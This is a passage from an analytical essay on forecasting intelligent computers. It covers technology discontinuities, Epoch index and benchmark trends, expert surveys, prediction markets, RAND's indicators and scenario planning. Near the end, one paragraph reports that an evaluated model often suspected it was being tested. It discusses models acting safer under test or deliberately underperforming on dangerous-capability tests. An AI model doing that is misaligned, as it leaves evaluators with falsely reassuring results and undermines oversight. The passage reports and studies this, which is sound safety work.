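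The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere read about each one and judged whether it had developed abruptly. Nineteen seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Sempere considered 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

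Sempere then guessed that a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would leave four in 50, or 8 per cent, which Sempere rounded up to 10. A little evidence supports the guess. AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere thought might have had a big discontinuity, and had found large, clear jumps in three.

AI Impacts measured its trends carefully but chose them because they seemed dramatic. Sempere's list is closer to a fair sample, but one person judged it, mostly from encyclopaedia entries. For a technology we know nothing else about, 10 per cent over its whole history seems a better starting point than 32 per cent.

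Sempere raised the estimated chance that AI is the kind of technology that jumps to about 30 per cent and, if it is, put the chance of a jump in each year at 2 per cent. Together these give a 0.6 per cent chance of a jump each year, though Sempere admitted to having no principled way of reaching that figure. Past rates might also stop applying once machines do most of the research, since people did the research behind every case on both lists.

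### The same measure applied to AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best available trend for testing AI in the same way. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many standard tests (benchmarks) into one number, so models can still be compared after any single test becomes too easy. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 when it was released at the start of September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch reported in its newsletter two days later that it scored 174. A five-point gain normally takes 4.3 months, but this one took a little over two, so by AI Impacts' method Fable 5.2 arrived about two months early.

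The lead is longer when measured from the trend line instead of the previous record. The line that Epoch AI fitted to its data in September gives about 168 for 9 November, which puts Fable 5.2 about five months ahead. GPT-6 Astra was already about three months ahead when it launched. Epoch also calculated a range that should contain the next record-breaking score nine times out of ten, and Fable 5.2's 174 is right at the top of it. Such a score is surprising, but one at least that high should occur about one time in twenty.

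Even two months may be too precise. Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the new score and the September line come from slightly different indexes. Older scores also vary between Epoch's tables. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, has 161.0 points in one and 162.5 in another, a difference equal to more than a month of progress. A single model's score is typically uncertain by about three points in either direction.

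A more important break came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Until then the best scores had risen by about 6 points a year. The record was 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6 less than three months later. At the old rate that gain would have taken 13 months, so o1-mini was about ten months ahead of the trend.

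Ten months is still far below AI Impacts' lowest threshold, but the pace then stayed high. Two years at 14 points a year adds 16 points more than two years at 6, which is over two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of AI capability and found a change of pace in the index and some of the others. Some of the measures use the same mathematics tests, so they confirm one another less strongly than independent measures would.

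Sharp changes in a technology's rate of progress often coincide with jumps. Grace found that the rate had changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 historical trends, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect fast progress to continue rather than pause until the old trend catches up.

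The ten-year threshold is a poor fit for AI. On the Epoch index, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, but only 120 points separate Fable 5.2 from the weakest model in Epoch's September data, a small 2023 system that scored 54. A two-year jump would be 28 points, slightly more than all the progress between June 2025 and November 2026. If that much progress came in a single day, AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

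The same threshold is very easy to meet for a technology that improves slowly. Explosives improved about fourfold in the thousand years before 1945, so an explosive 1.4 per cent stronger would have been ten years ahead of the trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold yearly growth in computing and methods for AI, so a developer who suddenly moved 10,000-fold ahead of everyone else would be only four years ahead of the trend.

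The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is weak evidence that its arrival will be gradual in a sense that matters to society. AI Impacts compares a change with the technology's own past, while Petersen's condition of speed compares it with the institutions that have to respond. Schools and courts do not adapt faster because a technology was already moving fast. A smooth trend also helps only the people who follow it. European ships grew fairly steadily for centuries, but people in the Americas who had never seen one encountered the result all at once.

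### How the choice of metric creates or hides a jump

Mathematics seems to be a much more dramatic case than the index. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI uses to test models, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Epoch had revised the problems in the meantime, so the first and last scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision can hardly explain most of the rise.

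A steady improvement can produce a curve like this. A score of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19 that a model solves a given problem, and 97.6 per cent means odds of about 41 to 1. Suppose the odds doubled at a constant pace, roughly every month and a half, throughout the 14 months. The score would have gone like this:

| Months after launch | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 9 | 79% |
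| 12 | 94% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

The score rises 61 points between the third month and the ninth, but only 19 over the next five months, although the odds improve at the same pace throughout. Epoch fits S-shaped curves like this one to relate each benchmark to its index of general ability. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in general ability brings a large gain in the score.

The two measures give different results even for the same pair of models. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, the Tier 4 score rose from below 10 per cent to 88 per cent, but the models are only 12.5 points apart on the Epoch index, or about 11 months of ordinary progress. A mathematician would reasonably call the change a break, even though someone who follows only the index could reasonably see it as a good year of progress.

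The ceiling at 100 per cent can also hide a jump, because even a much better model could add at most 2.4 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. Counting mistakes instead of correct answers helps for a while. From Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra, the share of problems solved rose by only about a tenth, but the share left unsolved fell by four-fifths.

AI agents are further from the maximum score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and Fable 5 16.1 per cent. In results Anthropic published in November, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3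 per cent.

Whether the last step was a jump depends on which curve the earlier scores are assumed to follow. From October 2025 to September 2026, the best score rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. On a straight line, the next 20 points should have taken a year. They took two months, so Fable 5.2 was ten months early. But the score had also grown more than eightfold over those 11 months, doubling about every three and a half months. On that trend, the rise from 21 to 41.3 per cent, just under one doubling, should have taken about three and a half months, so Fable 5.2 was only about a month and a half early. Three dates are too few to show which curve is right. Exponential growth cannot continue for long in any case, because two more doublings would take the score past 100 per cent.

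Comparing the same two models on several measures makes the problem clearer. The table adds scores from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* to those already given.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 174 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 41.4% | 51.4% |
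| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | About 21% | 41.3% |
| RoboDojo (control of a simulated robot) | 29.8% | 64.9% |

The case for a jump looks stronger for robots or freelance work than for programming, so the choice of tests can sway the conclusion. Companies announcing a new model also have a reason to publish the tests on which it gained most. The resulting list has the same bias as AI Impacts' collection of trends, and averaging its rows would exaggerate progress. The Epoch index is less exposed to this bias because it draws on many tests, but averaging them can conceal an abrupt change in one kind of work.

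Combined indexes also depend on which tests they include. The testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week in September 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the version in use when Astra came out. After the firm dropped a test that had become too easy and added harder ones, both scored 53. An analyst who joined the old scores to the new ones would see a sudden decline in AI, even though neither model had changed.

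A pass-or-fail measure can show no progress for years and then a sudden jump, even when the technology has been improving all along. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Scored as pass or fail, the results show no progress. If a later model meets the standard after an ordinary improvement, the number of passing models will go from zero to one in a day, much as aeroplanes entered the Atlantic speed record in 1919.

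## How the arrival of intelligent computers might be seen in advance

Firms with good forecasting systems can still be surprised. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, the management theorist Igor Ansoff (1975) noted that most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis already had modern forecasting and planning systems. Such systems need definite facts, and by the time the facts about a sudden change are definite, a firm may have no time to respond. Ansoff proposed using information earlier, while it is still vague. A manager might at first sense only that some threat exists, then learn where it will come from, and later learn what form it will take and what it will cost.

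Readers of Good's 1962 essay had reached the first of these stages. Since about 2020 it has also been fairly clear that the likely source is large neural networks that developers train with fast-growing amounts of computing power, though people still disagree about the form.

In her 2006 article *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, the Finnish futurist Elina Hiltunen reviewed the wild cards that other writers had listed and found that many were gradual changes. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight in Houston, agrees and cites his colleague Oliver Markley's observation that experts accepted global warming while the public was still unaware or unconvinced.

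Hiltunen's question suits AI well because much of the evidence was public. The signals in the table come from the review by Sarma and colleagues.

| Date | What anyone could see | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| From 2010 | Developers used four to six times as much computing each year to train the leading models | Much larger systems would soon follow |
| 2020 | Models' errors fell by a predictable amount as developers added computing and data | Larger systems would probably be better |
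| 2020–2023 | The best score on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, rose from about 43 to 86 per cent, close to the experts' 90 | Progress was broad |
| 2021–2023 | Scores on MATH, a mathematics test, rose much faster than forecasters had predicted | Even specialists expected too little |
| 2025 | The length of software task that AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019 | Week-long tasks might come before 2030 |

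As this list shows, machines had been beating forecasts in mathematics for about five years before the shock among young mathematicians in 2026. By Hiltunen's standard, this was largely a gradual change that many people had not been watching. But nobody could tell from the scores when a machine would solve a famous open problem, so the date could reasonably surprise even someone who had followed all of them.

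The right signals are also easy to pick out afterwards. In the 1980s companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. One of them was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a history quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016). An observer could have taken the boom as a sign that intelligent computers were near, and would have been wrong. Most of the more recent signals have the advantage of being measurements that anyone can repeat a year later.

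### Asking the researchers

The obvious way to estimate when intelligent computers will arrive is to ask the people who build AI, since they know things that outsiders do not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. A journal published the results in 2025, but they reflect opinions from autumn 2023.

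The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves, which gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 50 per cent date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey only a year before.

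The researchers also asked 774 respondents about the "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This gap makes little sense, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation made up of those tasks. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI.

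Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but the questions differed in several ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question came after questions on lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about what a surgeon does may make automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have imagined machines taking over the jobs, although they were instructed to consider only whether machines could do so.

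A smaller change of wording also changed the forecasts. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and they put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away. The other half, who received fixed years and supplied the probabilities, put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines these two answers, 2040 and 2057, so it is incomplete without the wording of the question.

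Wording matters less when researchers repeat the same question. The forecast date for general intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. A separate survey in late 2019, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports, also produced a date of 2060, and the few respondents who had also answered in 2016 gave, if anything, later dates than before. The forecast thus hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, after a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Yet for the 32 specific tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average forecast moved only one year earlier. Respondents had changed their minds far more about general intelligence than about the specific tasks it would require, which suggests that the general mood in the field explains part of the jump.

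One of those things has since happened very early. The respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, about three years after the survey. Experts in a 2025 survey had been split on how likely such a solution was by 2040. A quarter gave it an 81 per cent chance, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

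Forecasters have also underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one recent set soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so scores on later sets could be lower.

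*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a newer Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, which fits Markley's observation. Superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record at predicting events, gave the earliest date, 2028, although they had been slower than the experts to expect progress in 2021–2023.

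The experts' answers are not very consistent. They expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April. That is a little over one doubling in eight months, close to the long-run pace of one every seven months. At that pace, AI would manage eight-hour tasks by about September 2027. The experts either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or answered the two questions without comparing them.

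Individual forecasters have changed their predictions too. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

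Patel's and Erdil's dates are both much earlier than the 2023 survey's. Erdil's date for full automation is 76 years earlier, although Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades. The same article found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted the AI progress of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. A good short-term record therefore could not settle such disagreements, because forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what would follow from them.

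### Markets, computing power and trend lines

Forecasting platforms respond to news within days. On Metaculus, where users earn points for accuracy, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Its users have a strong record on short, well-defined questions. But a platform needs a test that somebody can check, and Metaculus's test for AGI is easier to meet than many common definitions, which makes its dates earlier.

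Real-money prediction markets work poorly for distant dates. Suppose a contract will pay a dollar at the end of 2045 if AGI exists by then. A trader is 80 per cent sure that it will, but could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere. Over 19 years, a dollar invested at that rate would grow to $2.53, so the contract is worth about 32 cents to the trader (80 cents divided by 2.53). Anyone who read that price as a probability would put the chance of AGI by 2045 at about 32 per cent, although the trader puts it at 80. If few people trade, someone with a stake in an AI company could also move the price cheaply.

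Models based on computing power replace some of the opinion with calculation. The most influential, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), estimates how much computing it would take to train a machine comparable to the human brain and when somebody could afford it. The first version gave a median date of about 2050, and analysts who later used newer data got dates around 2030. The idea is much older. Muehlhauser found only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extended trends in computer power to an estimate of the brain's computing power.

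Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude. How much this matters depends on how fast the supply of computing grows. If it grows fivefold a year, a machine that needs a thousand times more computing than expected arrives about four years late. If companies stopped spending more each year and relied on cheaper chips alone, the supply might grow by half each year, and the same error would mean a delay of about 17 years. A more basic weakness of forecasts based on these estimates is that they assume enough computing will produce general intelligence, which sceptics doubt. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but its results depend mainly on a guess about how fast machines can replace researchers.

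Extrapolation is the simplest method. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours in late 2025. Three more doublings would bring the horizon to about 40 hours, a working week. That would happen around August 2027 if each doubling took seven months, or by the end of 2026 if each took four.

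A trend line can help people notice a break in the trend only after the break has begun, which is a serious limitation for anyone trying to predict one.

Sarma and colleagues put little trust in any specific date but much more in the trend, since surveys, forecasting platforms and models have all shifted toward earlier dates. This seems right, but the methods are less independent than they look. Researchers who answer surveys read about the models, and people who bet on the platforms read about both, so one mistake could shift the forecasts from all three.

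### What past over-optimism shows

A common reply to any forecast of intelligent computers is that experts have always put them about twenty years away. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined 257 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The dates showed no sign of converging, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones still open. Good's guess of 1978 was 16 years away when he made it, and by 1970 he had moved it to about 1994, 24 years away.

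A well-known finding from the same data, that experts' predictions were no different from other people's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. The researchers had misread a column for how each person arrived at a prediction, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error. Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding ten years later.

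Armstrong's new analysis, which Grace published with the correction, suggests that the groups do differ. People working specifically on AGI made 54 per cent of their predictions for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. The numbers are small, but people who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do.

The early optimism was real, though later writers have exaggerated it. In a 1960 text, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work, but he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained enough other errors, including the name "Ronald Turing", to make his denial believable. Muehlhauser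 also describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which only 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

Past failed forecasts of intelligent computers are weaker evidence against today's forecasts than they seem. Until an event happens, every forecast of it has either failed or not yet come due. So a list of old forecasts of intelligent computers would contain no successes even if the forecasters had been sensible and only slightly early.

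Expert predictions that intelligent computers will arrive soon are evidence only if experts make them more often when they are true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that intelligent computers will arrive within 20 years. If experts would predict this 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent of the time when it was false, their prediction should raise the reader's estimate to 39 per cent. If they would predict it equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. Experts' habit of naming a date 15 to 25 years away is therefore a reason to give their predictions little weight, but it is not evidence that the machines are far off.

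Forecasts of specific tasks have a more mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the milestones from an earlier expert survey, though it describes the grading as subjective. Experts had expected computers to transcribe speech in varied accents as well as a person by 2026, and the article judges that computers did so in 2022. Experts had also expected computers to handle telephone banking as well as a human clerk by 2022, but this had not happened when the article appeared.

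A machine can pass a test sooner than forecasters expect, and passing it can still mean less than they thought it would. Many early AI researchers wrongly believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intellect. People who now expect success in mathematics to spread to all other intellectual work could be making the same mistake. Patel's forecast depends heavily on success spreading in this way. The case for expecting it is stronger than it was for chess, because the models that do mathematics also write programs and answer questions about medicine, whereas chess programs only played chess.

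Armstrong and colleagues also separated "grind", the progress that comes reliably from more work and money, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and they argued that if AI was as hard as that, predictions of when it would arrive would be much less reliable. In November 2026 AI produced the insight that proved the hypothesis. If machines can turn computing power into insight, some advances that once looked impossible to schedule may start to follow a trend. But nobody correctly predicted the date of this proof, so the warning about dates still stands.

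### RAND's five indicators

No method gives a reliable date for the arrival of intelligent computers, so it makes sense to watch for signs that it is close. These signs, called indicators, are measurable quantities that would change before or during the arrival. Sarma and colleagues propose five, with readings from early 2026 that are now partly out of date.

Whether present methods can lead to general intelligence depends partly on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems unlike any in a model's training data. In the RAND table of indicators, the best models score well below experts on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that memorising should not help with. But another chapter of the same report lists a score of about 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest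 tier. Models' results on a new kind of problem in the week it appears would now be more informative. If models repeatedly failed new kinds of problem at first and succeeded only after developers had trained for them, the case for a limit on present methods would be stronger.

Investment in computing shows whether developers can keep building larger systems. In early 2026 the largest training runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Spending alone shows what companies believe, and some may be spending mainly because they fear a rival. The results of the first $10 billion run should be more informative. If the model handled long and unfamiliar problems much better than its predecessors, larger systems would probably bring further gains. If it improved only on familiar tests, returns would be diminishing.

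Economic usefulness covers productivity and the depth of adoption. National statistics showed no clear effect from AI in early 2026. In a controlled trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now obsolete, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. A rise in national productivity would be strong evidence that AI was spreading through the economy, but it would be a late warning because many firms would already have reorganised their work.

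RAND's indicator for sensitive capabilities tracks what AI can do in cyberattacks, biology and autonomous operations. The reading in early 2026 was that models had extensive knowledge but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI models had found by December suggest that this reading is too low, at least for the mathematical part of the work. A further rise would matter before any product reached the market, so testers need access to models before release.

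To anticipate sudden gains, RAND puts the most weight on the automation of AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories record how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how much of the code the agents write, how often they make errors, and which kinds of problem researchers give them. In early 2026, AI was reported to speed up programming and experiments considerably, while people still set the direction and came up with the new hypotheses. The RAND report was written in a similar way, with language models drafting most of it and researchers directing and checking them. The most important evidence since then is METR's estimate in the autumn that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace.

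Observers have to follow both the automated share of research and the pace of progress. A rise in the share alone does not prove that progress is accelerating, because discoveries may be getting harder at the same time. If both rise, the feedback loop is probably getting stronger.

People can also decide beforehand what a result would mean. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Forecasters who have answered such a question will find it harder to explain the result away later.

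### Why the readings can mislead

Tests of AI models become less useful over time. MMLU was a hard test in 2020, but by 2024 so many models scored in the high 80s that it could hardly distinguish between them. Some scores are also too high because the questions have leaked into the training data. When researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that its training data might have included the questions.

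Companies can also influence the results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's performance. The new proofs of 2026 are better evidence of mathematical ability than any score, because nobody could have leaked the answers to unsolved problems.

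Companies hold the best evidence about the automation of research, and little of it may reach the public. Anthropic, for example, removed material from METR's review. If only one laboratory published figures on this automation, it would help its competitors and might attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories agree on common formats now, so that they could later share totals with regulators without revealing their methods. Until something like this exists, outsiders have to rely on companies' own statements and occasional reviews.

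Occasional reviews may also be too slow. If an ability doubles every three months, the true figure could be 16 times the published one just before the next yearly report appears.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This does not prove that the model changes its behaviour, but a model that did could act more safely in a test than in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Low scores on those tests would then be falsely reassuring. Testers can look for such differences by comparing test results with records of ordinary use, although the companies hold most of those records too.

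## How to prepare without knowing the date

Neither forecasts nor indicators give a reliable date for intelligent computers, so people have to prepare without one. Planners usually write several scenarios and check a policy against each. This helps only if some scenarios include a discontinuity, and official scenarios often don't.

### Why official scenarios leave out breaks

In *Global Discontinuity* (2023), Dale Rothman, Paul Raskin and colleagues reviewed several decades of scenarios for the world's society and environment. Almost all of them described smooth change from the present. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios from an influential set in the early 2000s. After the recession that began in 2008, many scenario writers concluded that short-lived events would have little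 effect on long-term patterns.

Rothman and colleagues partly blame a belief that history is gradual, or at least a hope that shocks will average out. Scientists also dislike claims they can't prove, and a prediction of a sudden break looks like one. Governments take part in many official assessments, so cautious officials from many countries have to agree on the text. The need for agreement even kept the IPCC from giving its scenarios imaginative titles.

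Modellers add to the problem by fitting smooth equations to past data. Suppose a model relates the number of office clerks to income and population over the past thirty years. It can project more clerks or fewer, but its equations don't allow for half of them losing their jobs in two years because a machine can do the work.

The seven researchers base this diagnosis on long experience in the field and did not measure how much each cause matters. Five of them belong to the Great Transition Initiative, a network that promotes deep social change, so they have a reason to want such futures taken seriously. The researchers concede that business and military planners, whom they mostly left out, may pay more attention to surprises.

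They also call continuity arguably the least plausible future, which goes too far. Kahn and Wiener's thousand futures showed that a future without surprises can be very unlikely yet still more likely than any particular surprise. The better argument for including breaks is that smooth scenarios give planners no practice with abrupt change. Rothman and colleagues recommend a wider mix of participants, models that can represent sudden change, and perhaps a code of ethics to counter excessive caution.

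### Petersen's three rules

Petersen's essay *Wild Cards* gives three rules for people who want to consider breaks. They must think about a wild card before it happens, because doing so afterwards has no value. They need good information, including early warnings and advice from outside their usual circle. They should also expect to need unusual methods, because political, economic and military influence may not be enough.

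The first rule is nearly a truism, but planners often neglect it. If a hospital waits until its computers fail to work out how to run for a week without them, it will be too late. Petersen is too hopeful when he adds that solutions become obvious as people learn more about an event. People have learned a great deal about AI since 1962, but researchers still have no reliable way to ensure that a machine more capable than humans would act as researchers intend. Petersen also suggests unusual methods, including intuition, creativity training and even dreamwork, but offers no evidence that they help. His rules also don't cover which wild cards to study or how much to spend on them.

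### Planning by plausibility

In the 1940s and 1950s, the English economist G. L. S. Shackle developed a way to choose between plans without using probabilities. Derbyshire argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that scenario planners should adopt it.

Shackle accepted probability for repeatable events, such as coin tosses. He objected to using it for what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody can face the same choice again. Derbyshire's example is the oil company Shell, which cut its refining capacity before the oil crises of the 1970s. Shell could not repeat the decision a hundred times to see how often it turned out well, and neither could a government deciding whether to let a company build a machine more capable than people.

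Shackle's other objection was that probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a planner gives a 40 per cent chance that intelligent computers arrive before 2040, 40 per cent that they arrive later and 20 per cent that they never do. A colleague then points out that governments might ban them, and the planner, who had not considered this, gives it a 20 per cent chance. The other figures have to shrink to 32, 32 and 16, although the planner has learned nothing else about those outcomes.

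Shackle asked instead how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred, on a scale from no surprise to astonishment. Adding an outcome to this scale doesn't change the ratings of the others. For each plan, the decision-maker identifies the gain and the loss that stand out most, given their size and how surprising they would be, then compares the plans on those two outcomes.

Suppose a health service is deciding whether to halve its training of radiologists because machines may soon read scans. The striking gain from the cut is a large saving, which would surprise nobody. The striking loss is a ten-year shortage of doctors if courts refuse to let hospitals rely on machines, which would be only mildly surprising. If the service keeps training at the old rate, the worst plausible result is that some radiologists have to change speciality. A service that fears large losses would therefore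 keep training at the old rate, and it can decide this without estimating any probabilities.

Shell's planners avoided assigning probabilities to scenarios because, when they did, participants stopped examining the ones with low probabilities, including some that could have been very damaging.

A common reply to Shackle is to reserve some probability for "something else". He answered that this merely admits the list of outcomes may be incomplete, and that the planner would still have to adjust the other probabilities whenever a new outcome was discovered. But this objection is weaker than it looks, because a detective who learns of a fourth suspect should become a little less sure about the other three. Shackle's surprise scale also rates a 5 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance similarly if neither would astonish anyone, which is little help in setting a budget. Plausibility seems better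 for choosing which futures to study, while probability, however rough, seems better for deciding how much to spend on them.

### When preparation pays

Often a planner needs to know only whether the probability is above a certain level. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit, an unprepared arrival would cost 100, and preparation removes 30 per cent of that loss. If the probability of arrival is p, preparation saves 30p on average, so it pays when

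30p > 1

Preparing is worthwhile when p is above 1/30, or about 3.3 per cent, so people who disagree about whether the chance is 10 or 60 per cent can still agree to prepare.

The answer depends just as much on how well the preparation works:

| Share of the loss removed | Probability above which preparation pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | Never |

For intelligent computers, this share is probably harder to estimate than the probability. Nobody has tested a preparation against the real event.

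The calculation also justifies only the first step. A second programme that cost 19 units and removed another 30 per cent of the original loss would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 63 per cent. But if the possible loss is large enough, the calculation seems to justify almost anything. With a loss of a million units, the threshold for the first step falls to about one in 300,000.

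Sarma and colleagues warn against using catastrophic risks in this way to defend every extra precaution. Excessive preparation does real harm, but the harm is hard to measure. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, and nobody can list the research projects that people never started. The sum leaves out this harm and the good that intelligent computers might do, but it also leaves out benefits of preparation that come even if the machines never arrive, such as more secure software.

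Waiting also has value, because preparation may be cheaper or better targeted next year. But a government can't build a working benefits system in the month that unemployment doubles.

Some preparations might also hasten the event. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) suggests that better forecasting tools could alert investors when AGI is within reach, and that more investment could bring it sooner, with a smaller share of the money going to safety. Forecasts have affected the computer industry before. Gordon Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

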